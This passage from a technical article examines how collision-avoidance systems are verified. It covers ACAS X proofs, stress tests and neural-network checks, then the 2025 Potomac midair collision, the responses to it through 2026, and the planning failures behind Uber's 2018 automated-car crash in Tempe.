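| g/3 | 353 | 139 | 278 | 545 |
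| g/2 | 399 | 164 | 669 | 899 |

The largest figure is 0.14% of the states, and the smallest is 28 times lower. A slower pilot can reduce the count, because a state counts only if another advisory would have passed, and with a slow pilot, often none would. The number of states without any acceptable advisory rises from 11.0 billion for the fastest pilots to between 11.6 and 14.2 billion for the slowest.

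These percentages are not collision risks, because the grid includes combinations of speed and position that aircraft rarely reach, and Jeannin and colleagues did not weight the states by how often they occur. Passing the test guarantees safety, but some counterexamples are also safe, partly because the test fixes the second advisory in advance, while ACAS X can wait and choose it based on how the pilot flies.

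In some counterexamples, though, the advice is clearly bad. In one, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, and both are descending. The pilot is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the table's advisory is to keep descending. The strongest descent advisory in ACAS X is 2,500 feet per minute, which doesn't add enough speed to get clear, and a reversal would take effect too late. An initial advisory to climb would have worked.

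The proofs are about the safe regions, and the comparison with the table is only a very large test. The comparison covers the grid points but not the interpolated values in the 29,212,664 regions between them. It also assumes that the system has the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft.

### An intruder that changes course

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is a serious limit. It failed at Überlingen, where both aircraft began to descend. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed part of this assumption by modeling the encounter as a two-player game. The formula P → [α] Q now means that the pilot of one's own aircraft has a strategy that prevents an NMAC whatever the intruder does.

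The intruder may accelerate up or down at any rate up to a limit c and may change its acceleration at any time. The pilot of the other aircraft has to choose an acceleration without knowing the intruder's, because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration. To climb away, the pilot accelerates at g/4 + c until reaching the advised speed relative to the intruder. The relative acceleration is then at least g/4 even if the intruder accelerates upward at c, so the old safe region still applies. After that, the pilot keeps accelerating at c in case the intruder does the same.

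The proof guarantees that such a strategy exists, but ACAS X advisories don't require pilots to fly it. If c is g/8, the pilot must accelerate at 3g/8 instead of the standard g/4. Every further ten seconds at g/8 adds about 2,400 feet per minute, nearly the full climb rate required by the strongest advisory. If the pilot gives only the standard response and the intruder accelerates at g/4 in the same direction, the pilot gains no vertical speed relative to the intruder.

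Cleaveland and colleagues also proved a version in which the intruder controls the closing speed, between zero and a fixed maximum, but cannot turn around and chase. The safe region is smaller in this version because it has to hold for every closing speed. Their proof for a sequence of advisories, the realistic case, allows the intruder to manoeuvre vertically but not horizontally. They did not compare any of the new results with the ACAS X table.

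The game is pessimistic when both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system, because the two systems coordinate. It is the right model for an intruder that has no such system or whose crew ignores the system's advisories.

### Searching for the most likely failure

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) ran the ACAS X software itself in a simulator to look for failures. Some failure is nearly always possible, because another aircraft can swerve at the last moment, so they searched for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

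The search is an MDP in its own right. Its actions determine what the pilots do when they aren't responding to an advisory, and its rewards are

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability density of what the pilots just did
- at the end, a bonus if there was an NMAC, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if there wasn't

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among all the paths to an NMAC, the most likely one has the highest total reward. The penalty for a miss guides the search towards closer encounters. Lee and colleagues had only a compiled program from the FAA and couldn't read its internal state, so their algorithm controls the seeds of the simulator's random numbers. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same flight. The algorithm uses Monte Carlo tree search, a reinforcement learning method that tries many sequences and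 returns more often to the beginnings that have scored well.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft that both carried a Run 13 prototype, and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18. The pilots always obeyed advisories, starting five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one, and the sensors had no noise. In several NMACs, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay. One pilot then started the advised climb from below the other aircraft, and the system reversed the advisory too late. Other NMACs involved fast turns, sudden dives, or pilots who moved against the advisory before complying.

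The starting positions were likely to lead to an NMAC, and the algorithm then searched for the worst possible outcome, so the 18% is not a failure rate. Ordinary random simulation found no NMACs in the same computing time.

With three aircraft, the search found an NMAC in 25 of 100 encounters, and some of these encounters exposed a design flaw. Aircraft coordinate in pairs. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they move around it. In the encounters that exposed the flaw, all three aircraft got conflicting messages, so they received the same instruction and flew towards each other without separating vertically. The developers of both TCAS and ACAS X already knew of the problem and were working on it.

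Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't. They started from 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 paths from 10 starting encounters contained an NMAC only with ACAS X. In the opposite search, 39 paths from 22 starting encounters contained an NMAC only with TCAS. The difference favours ACAS X, but the numbers are small and paths from the same starting encounter aren't independent.

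In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 4,800 feet per minute. TCAS warns both crews early enough, but ACAS X waits longer, and the climbing aircraft can't level off in time. Waiting reduces unnecessary alerts, but here it causes a near mid-air collision.

### A neural network in place of the table

The table has to fit into an aircraft's avionics, and its size grows with the number of states and advisories. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce it in much less memory. Because a network only approximates the table, its advisory can differ from the table's in any state, and the table's optimality does not apply to the network.

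Neural network verification can check such a network over a whole range of inputs instead of at sample points. Katz and colleagues give the example of checking that the network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below.

Many networks consist of units that output max(0, x), so each unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of x. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and a linear programme can find its lowest value. Suppose a tiny network computes how much better it is to climb than to descend when the intruder's relative altitude is h hundred feet:

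D(h) = 0.2 + max(0, −h − 1) − max(0, h + 0.5)

For an intruder 50, 100 or 150 feet below, D is positive and the network advises a climb, so a test at 50-foot intervals would find nothing wrong. A solver that goes through the on and off cases finds that D = −0.3 − h for h between −0.5 and 0. D is therefore negative when the intruder is less than 30 feet below, and the network advises a descent towards it.

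A network with 300 units, each either on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, so a solver must rule out most of them without examining each one. Reluplex, a 2017 solver that its developers applied to ACAS X networks, extends the standard method for linear programmes and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when necessary.

A verified property of this kind concerns one decision at one moment, so the network may correctly advise a climb but do it too late. Cleaveland and colleagues note that these solvers don't handle continuous motion and accept only regions with straight edges, while the safe regions have partly parabolic edges.

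According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS X networks had by October 2025 helped start a field of research that now covers many other safety-critical systems. Katz and colleagues also expect that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes. The ACAS X standard that regulators accepted still uses a table rather than a neural network.

### Average risk and worst case

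The simulated risk ratio and the worst-case proof fail in different ways. Lee and colleagues reproduce results for a late prototype of ACAS X on three sets of encounters.

| Encounters simulated | NMAC probability with TCAS | With ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 million | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| 6 million | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

With so many encounters, chance is unlikely to explain such a spread. The estimated benefit of ACAS X depends on which encounters the simulator generates, and a dangerous situation missing from the encounter model doesn't affect the risk ratio.

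The proofs don't depend on how often an encounter occurs, but they hold only for pilots who respond as assumed. If the assumed delay is five seconds and a pilot takes six, the theorem doesn't apply. This matters if weak or incorrect responses are as common as the study that AVweb cites suggests. Allowing for worse pilot responses broadens the guarantee but requires earlier advisories, as the 44.7 seconds in the climb example show. In one set of about 293,000 encounters, ACAS X issued half as many alerts as TCAS, but a system that passed the strictest test in every state would probably lose much of that advantage. The proofs don't weigh alerts against collisions, so they can't show whether that would be worthwhile.

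Neither the comparison with the safe regions nor the stress tests included sensor noise, so they provide little evidence about how well ACAS X chooses when the other aircraft's position is uncertain.

The developers had independently found the "do not climb" problem in simulation and set out to fix it in a later version, but they tolerated counterexamples in which a later advisory resolves the conflict. Jeannin and colleagues turned the remaining counterexamples into short test encounters and gave them to the ACAS X team. This is probably the best use of them, since the team can then simulate the encounters to find which ones matter for the full system.

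All these counts come from prototypes and may not hold for the approved table. The safe regions don't depend on the version. They represent the pilot's delay and acceleration with symbols instead of fixed numbers, so engineers can check a new table against them without writing a new proof.

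## The 2025 midair collision over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 64 people on the jet and all three soldiers in the helicopter died. The jet carried a working collision-avoidance system, which issued a traffic alert 19 seconds before the impact but never issued an instruction to climb.

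The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the last minutes from radar and the aircraft's recorders. According to its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, to make room for departures. The captain was reluctant but agreed. The jet then had to swing out to the east and turn back left across the river. Helicopter Route 4 ran down the river's east bank, underneath that approach. The Black Hawk was flying south along it at night for its pilot's annual evaluation with night-vision goggles.

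About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33, but the word "circling" didn't get through. The jet was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning his crew would keep clear by eye. The NTSB thinks he was probably looking at the wrong aircraft. Twenty seconds before the impact, the controller asked again whether the crew saw the jet, then told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight. The jet's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before the collision, and the helicopter's crew never realised they were about to hit anything.

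### A route under an approach path

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first blamed the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review it regularly and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. It then cited the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation to keep traffic moving. It also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the plane visually, an overloaded tower team, and the Army, which hadn't made sure that pilots knew how far their altimeters could be off. It listed the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft only among the contributing factors.

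The geometry supports that order. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the agency's chairwoman, Homendy, told Congress that a helicopter over the east bank at 200 feet, the route's maximum altitude, would have about 75 feet of vertical separation from a jet approaching runway 33, and less if it strayed towards the middle of the river. Seventy-five feet is within the vertical limit for a near midair collision (NMAC), so a helicopter and a jet that reached the crossing together could have an NMAC even if both followed their charted paths exactly.

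The helicopter was also too high that night, and it hit the jet at about 278 feet. The NTSB found that the helicopter's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, because several small errors, each within tolerance, added up. The crew would have believed they were below the maximum altitude.

There were many warnings before the collision. FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 include 4,067 encounters in which a helicopter on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 1,000 feet of an airplane, and 348 within 500 feet. The FAA had not used the data to track such encounters before the accident. Another FAA system automatically flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the staff who reviewed them classified none as a near midair collision. The FAA also could not produce records of the annual reviews its own rules require for helicopter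 route charts.

### Why the jet's pilots got no instruction

The jet carried the older, rule-based TCAS, which gives only traffic alerts, not resolution advisories, below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. The jet was at 448 feet when TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic".

The airline told its pilots to look for the other aircraft after a traffic alert, but not to manoeuvre on the alert alone. The spoken alert doesn't include a direction, so the crew would have had to find the helicopter first on a cockpit display and then outside, while turning onto final approach at night. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude TCAS stops giving instructions, and only one answered correctly. A pilot who doesn't know the limit could easily take the absence of an instruction to mean the threat is minor.

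The NTSB concluded that TCAS operated as designed but was ineffective because of its activation criteria and altitude limits. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the Board, describes the limits as a trade-off to reduce unnecessary alerts. Originally, aircraft waiting to take off triggered advisories in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which removes much of that problem, but nobody adjusted the limits.

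ACAS Xa, the optimised system for airliners, has the same limits. In MDP terms, the 900-foot limit works like an infinite penalty on every resolution advisory below that height, so the best action there is always to give none, however accurately the system models the aircraft or the pilots.

### Simulating the encounter with newer systems

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with different equipment. It ran each configuration at least 100 times with varying surveillance errors. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts but obeyed every resolution advisory, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The simulation treated the aircraft as points, so the laboratory counted near midair collisions (NMACs) instead of collisions.

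| Equipment in the simulation | Who could receive a resolution advisory | Risk of an NMAC, compared with the equipment on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Jet with ACAS Xa, current limits | Nobody | No change |
| Jet with TCAS, advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Jet crew | More than 65% lower |
| Jet with ACAS Xa, advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Jet crew | More than 90% lower |
| Helicopter with draft ACAS Xr, jet with TCAS and current limits | Helicopter crew | More than 50% lower |

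With its current limits, ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew a traffic alert about 27 seconds before the collision, about 8 seconds earlier than TCAS did, but it still would have given no instruction. The first row shows "no change" because the simulation assumes that pilots don't manoeuvre on a traffic alert. A real crew might have used the extra 8 seconds to find the helicopter, but the simulation can't show how likely that was.

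Lowering the limit would have helped even with the old rules, and the optimised policy adds to that benefit only if the limit is lowered. In the general FAA studies that the NTSB cites, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% over TCAS. In this encounter, the improvement was either zero or more than 90%, depending on the limit, which is set outside the optimised table.

The choice of 300 feet also matters. The jet descended from 448 to 341 feet in 13 seconds. At that rate, it passed 400 feet about 13 seconds before the impact and would have reached 300 feet only about a second before it. A crew making the standard response needs about ten seconds, including the five-second delay, to get 100 feet above its old path. With a limit of 400 feet, the system would have had roughly six seconds after the actual traffic alert to issue an advisory. Lincoln Laboratory also simulated that limit, but the NTSB's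 report gives a risk figure only for 300 feet.

The NTSB thinks the crew would probably have obeyed an advisory, since the airline trained them to respond promptly. That is reasonable, but assuming a perfect response every time is optimistic for a jet turning at 400 feet in the dark. The summary of the NTSB's report also describes the result as a 90% cut in the risk of a midair collision, which the simulation didn't measure.

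A single encounter also can't show how many unnecessary advisories lower limits would cause, and Washington would have had many. Ground receivers were already recording about 15 TCAS resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport, and helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other about 390 times a month. The tower had a similar problem with its alarm for possible conflicts, which was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident. It sounded again 26 seconds before the collision, and about six seconds later the controller asked a question instead of ordering a turn. The NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether it can safely lower the limits, and to require the change only if it can.

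The helicopter had no collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, would have more than halved the risk with no change to the jet. But the draft design stops issuing alerts below 200 feet, so in some runs it issued none. The Black Hawk was above that height only because it exceeded the route's 200-foot maximum. A helicopter that kept to that limit would have had little or no protection from the draft system. Lincoln Laboratory expects a much larger benefit if alerts continue down to 100 feet.

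The results indicate that having the new system on either aircraft alone would have lowered the risk substantially, provided that it could issue instructions at that height and the other aircraft had a transponder that answered, as the helicopter's did. But neither aircraft could have had the new system. The NTSB wrote in January 2026 that no ACAS Xa system was in operation anywhere, and nobody sold the hardware for this type of jet. European regulators accepted the standard only in March 2025, two months after the accident.

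### Warnings from broadcast positions

Most aircraft in busy US airspace must broadcast their satellite-derived position, altitude and speed about once a second through ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). ADS-B In equipment receives these broadcasts and shows the traffic to pilots, but it gives no resolution advisories, and the FAA doesn't require it.

In a separate simulation, the NTSB worked out what alerts such a display would have given each crew. The jet's pilots would have heard a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, placing the helicopter straight ahead and below them, three miles away, and a second alert 35 seconds before the collision. The first would have come 40 seconds before the TCAS alert they actually got.

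The Black Hawk wasn't broadcasting its position over ADS-B Out because its transponder settings were wrong, and the military considered the flight sensitive and therefore exempt from the requirement to broadcast. When an aircraft isn't broadcasting, ground stations can track its transponder and send its position to others, and the NTSB used that data in the simulation. The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast didn't contribute to the accident, because the jet had no equipment to receive it.

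The helicopter crew carried tablets with an app that could have shown an alert 48 seconds before the collision for traffic straight ahead, two miles away and 500 feet above. The crew almost certainly never received this information. The pilots probably had the tablets strapped to their thighs, and Army pilots told investigators that they didn't watch the tablets on these low routes because flying took all their attention. The app could also speak its alerts, but the helmets weren't connected to the tablets, and nobody would have heard the alerts over the noise of the helicopter.

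According to an FAA guide, a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. In one model based on flight tests, which Homendy cites, pilots closing at 120 knots in daylight don't reach an 85% chance of spotting the other aircraft until 12 seconds before the collision. Over the Potomac, the aircraft were closing at about 200 knots, at night, against city lights. Field trials found that a traffic alert makes a visual search about eight times as effective, so a warning 59 seconds before the collision would have helped the pilots a great deal.

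The alerts might still not have prevented the crash. Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026) quotes Homendy telling senators that the crash "wouldn't have occurred" under a Senate bill to require ADS-B In. The NTSB's simulation shows when the alerts would have sounded, but not whether the crews would then have located each other and turned away. The NTSB's report concludes, more cautiously, that better traffic information could have let the jet's crew act earlier.

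### The response up to December 2026

The quickest measures needed no new equipment. The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the accident and removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Formalizes Permanent Restrictions for Aircraft* reports that a January 2026 rule made the restrictions permanent, with exceptions for essential flights. *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator* told senators that in March 2026 the agency had suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in busy airspace nationwide. Controllers must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart. These changes address the main items in the probable cause and would have protected flight 5342 whatever system it carried.

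Progress on equipment has been slower. In a letter dated 17 February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever it requires ADS-B Out. It also asked for ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and for ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once a standard exists. AVweb reports that the NTSB later judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In. The FAA has not indicated whether it will require ADS-B In.

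The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. It would have required ADS-B In by the end of 2031, but the Pentagon withdrew its support, and in February 2026 the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. The NTSB objected that the first version of the House's own bill, the ALERT Act, didn't meet its recommendations. Reuters' *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms* (2026) reports that the revised text would require collision-avoidance systems on airplanes by the end of 2031 as well as the use of ADS-B.

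The House passed the revised bill in April by 396 votes to 10. In CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, the victims' families object that the bill relies on technology that isn't ready for the market, and that operators will therefore ask for waivers. They have a point, especially about helicopters, because ACAS Xr has no finished standard. ADS-B In is further along, but it isn't ready for every aircraft. No ADS-B In equipment was certified for the CRJ700, the type of jet that crashed, at the time of the accident.

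AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* reports that the agreement in principle of 17 November 2026 would require aircraft that carry ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well, but that the negotiators had not settled the requirements for military aircraft. Senator Ted Cruz, who leads the Senate's side, says in CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* that he aims to pass the bill before the end of the year.

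The next day, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a review that Congress had requested. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reports that the review makes 25 recommendations and finds that some weaknesses in safety oversight persist. The review committee wants faster work on the standard and certification of collision-avoidance systems for helicopters, followed by a requirement to install them, starting with helicopters that fly near airplanes around busy airports. For aircraft without such a system, it recommends ADS-B In displays and alerts. AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* adds that the Army's risk assessment before the accident flight did not explicitly list a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard.

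The Army wants to resume helicopter training near the airport. CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights near location of deadly Washington, D.C* reports that Homendy said flights could restart as early as 1 December 2026. The FAA, which would have to approve them, said it had received no formal request.

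## Automated cars: planning at crossings and the 2018 death in Tempe

People who build automated cars are drawn to proof partly because fatal crashes are so rare per mile that test drives can't quickly show whether a car is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safe. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

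### The 275-million-mile calculation

If a fleet has a probability F of a death in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, n must be so large that a fleet with rate F would have only a 5% chance of getting that far:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

For F = 0.0000000109, the top of the fraction is −2.996 and the bottom is almost exactly −F, so the result is 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

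A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, because it would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet with half the human death rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it would pass 74% of the time. A single death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers.

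Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need ways to demonstrate safety besides test driving. Computing a policy's crash probability in a model takes hours instead of years and puts nobody at risk. The result depends on what the model includes and how much weight a crash is given relative to everything else.

### When to brake for a pedestrian

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb. Braking carries a penalty of 1, for the delay and the jolt, and a crash carries a penalty of C. If the pedestrian steps out, the car will hit them unless it has braked. If p is the probability that the pedestrian steps out, driving on has an expected penalty of p · C. The optimal policy is therefore to brake when p · C is more than 1, or equivalently when p is more than 1/C.

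The car brakes only if the chance of a pedestrian stepping out is above 0.1% when C = 1,000, or above 10% when C = 10. Suppose each version passes 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 900 have a 0.05% chance of stepping out, 90 have a 2% chance and 10 have a 30% chance.

| Cost of a crash | Pedestrians the car brakes for | Expected number of people hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 |

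The second car hits five times as many people as the first, but each is optimal for the costs it was given. The ACAS X team spent 15 months adjusting costs of this kind.

The car also has to estimate p, because it can't observe what the pedestrian intends. Suppose 2% of people standing at this kerb intend to cross in front of the car, and the car sees this one lean forward. If 60% of those who intend to cross lean forward, and 3% of the others do, Bayes' rule raises p from 2% to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.0294) = 29%. The car with C = 10 now brakes, while the car with C = 1,000 was already braking at 2%.

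### Turning at a junction with hidden intentions

*Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) applied this reasoning to a car at a T-junction without traffic lights. The car starts from a standstill and turns left or right along a fixed path through traffic from both directions. The planner chooses an acceleration every quarter of a second. Because it can't observe the other drivers' behaviour directly, the problem is a POMDP.

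| Part of the model | Content |
|---|---|
| State | Position, heading, speed and acceleration of every car, and whether each other driver is holding a constant speed or a constant acceleration |
| Actions | Brake at 4 or 2 m/s², keep the same speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s² |
| Observations | The other cars' positions and speeds, with typical errors of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s |
| Rewards | 100 for getting across, −2,000 for a collision, and about −5 for every quarter-second step |

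For each other car, the software runs two tracking filters, one for each kind of behaviour. If a car slows down, its movement fits the constant-acceleration filter better, and the software raises the probability of that behaviour. For each decision, the planner simulates 2,000 possible futures from this belief, up to 15 steps ahead, and picks the action with the best average result. This form of Monte Carlo tree search converges on the optimal policy as the number of simulations grows. With 2,000 simulations the result is approximate, and the method provides no measure of how far it is from the optimum.

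For comparison, Bouton and colleagues used a fixed rule under which the car goes when every other car is at least 4.5 seconds from the crossing point. They chose 4.5 seconds because it gave no collisions in a thousand simulations without being too cautious. They tested both methods with a thousand runs for each turn, in a traffic simulator whose drivers follow a different model from the planner's.

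| | Right turn: planner | Right turn: fixed rule | Left turn: planner | Left turn: fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to cross | 10.65 s | 10.73 s | 10.37 s | 10.77 s |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Successful crossings | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Average time other traffic spent braking | 0.37 s | 0.12 s | 0.38 s | 0.19 s |

The results show that the planner is faster than the rule but give no sign that it is safer. The abstract nevertheless states that it outperforms the rule on several measures of safety and efficiency. In denser traffic, the planner made right turns up to six seconds faster on average. In left turns, it collided twice in a thousand runs and timed out in another eight, while the rule completed the turn every time. The difference in collisions could easily be chance, since a rule with no collisions in a thousand runs could still have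 a true collision rate of 0.3%.

Bouton and colleagues think the collisions may have happened because the planner's model of other drivers differed from the simulator's. The planner's predictions of where the other cars would be in 2.5 seconds were off by 2.15 metres on average. They expect that a better model could eliminate the collisions.

The planner's behavior also depends on its rewards. The penalty is about 20 points for each second, and a collision is penalized as much as 100 seconds of delay, so the planner will accept about one percentage point more collision risk to save one second. In left turns, it saved 0.4 seconds per crossing, worth about 8 points, and lost about 4 points per run from two collisions in a thousand runs. Leaving aside the runs that timed out, the planner therefore scores better than the rule that never crashed. Raising the collision penalty would change that,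 but the car would wait longer.

The 2017 planner leaves out pedestrians and assumes nothing blocks the car's view. Bouton and other colleagues added pedestrians in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019). Its model has an extra state variable for a road user who isn't in the scene yet but might arrive. The method solves the problem for one car and one pedestrian, then uses that solution at a crowded junction, much as ACAS X looks up each intruder separately.

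### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

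| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
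| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. Without them it couldn't work out her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted for more than a moment, the software assumed that she was moving in that lane's normal direction of traffic. Before the last 1.2 seconds, it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

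The software also never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not programmed to assume that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured speed, after continuously classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

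The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.71 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software didn't alert the operator at the start of the delay. When the delay ended, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

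The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so again from six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's operator was alone because the company had cut the crew from two people to one in late 2017. Uber had a camera pointing at her but rarely checked the recordings.

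The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's software switched off while driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's walk. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate closed-track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed greatly before hitting it.

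### What a verified optimal policy would have changed

In Tempe, a verified solver would have received the wrong state for more than four seconds. If the state shows a bicycle riding along the next lane, the best action is to keep driving, and a proof of optimality would have confirmed that choice.

The missing pedestrian behaviour is a fault in the model. In the braking example, a model that gives p = 0 makes the expected cost of driving on 0 for every value of C, so no crash penalty, however large, would make the car brake. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. From that distance, the car could have stopped by braking at a little over a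 quarter of g, well under Uber's limit. With the right prediction, there would have been no emergency, and the delay would not have applied.

The one-second delay is the part that optimisation could have improved, because it is a choice between actions under uncertainty. Uber's rule imposed the same delay however likely the hazard was to be real. Suppose one alarm in a hundred is real, and the model assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless hard stop and 1,000 to a crash. Waiting then has an expected penalty of 10, compared with about 1 for braking, so the optimal policy brakes at once. But if the model assumes that the operator will take over in time in 95% of real emergencies, the expected penalty for waiting falls to 0.5 and waiting becomes optimal. A solver using that assumption could have produced Uber's delay and proved it optimal under the model.

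The rule against braking when a collision was unavoidable also has a counterpart in optimisation. If a crash carries the same penalty at every speed, the optimal policy doesn't brake once a collision is certain, because braking gains nothing. The 2011 version of ACAS X stayed silent in the last five seconds for the same reason. Bouton and colleagues' planner also has a fixed collision penalty. Without a discount, the optimal policy in that model would accelerate into a collision that the car couldn't avoid, because accelerating carries the smallest penalty and ends the trip sooner. An objective for a real car has to penalise a crash at 39 mph much more heavily than one at 15 mph.

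Even without the delay, braking would have helped only a little under Uber's other limits. If braking had begun 1.2 seconds before impact and built up at no more than 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. With a limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These limits are constraints on the policy, like the 900-foot limit on advisories over Washington, and a solver would have treated them as fixed.

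People at Uber, rather than a planner, decided to switch off the Volvo's factory emergency braking, put one person in the car and leave the recordings unwatched. The NTSB traced much of this to an inadequate safety culture. It found that Uber had removed layers of protection without replacing them, although any developer testing on public roads should expect its software to fail sometimes. After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the delay and put a second person back in the car.

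### Crash rates of driverless cars

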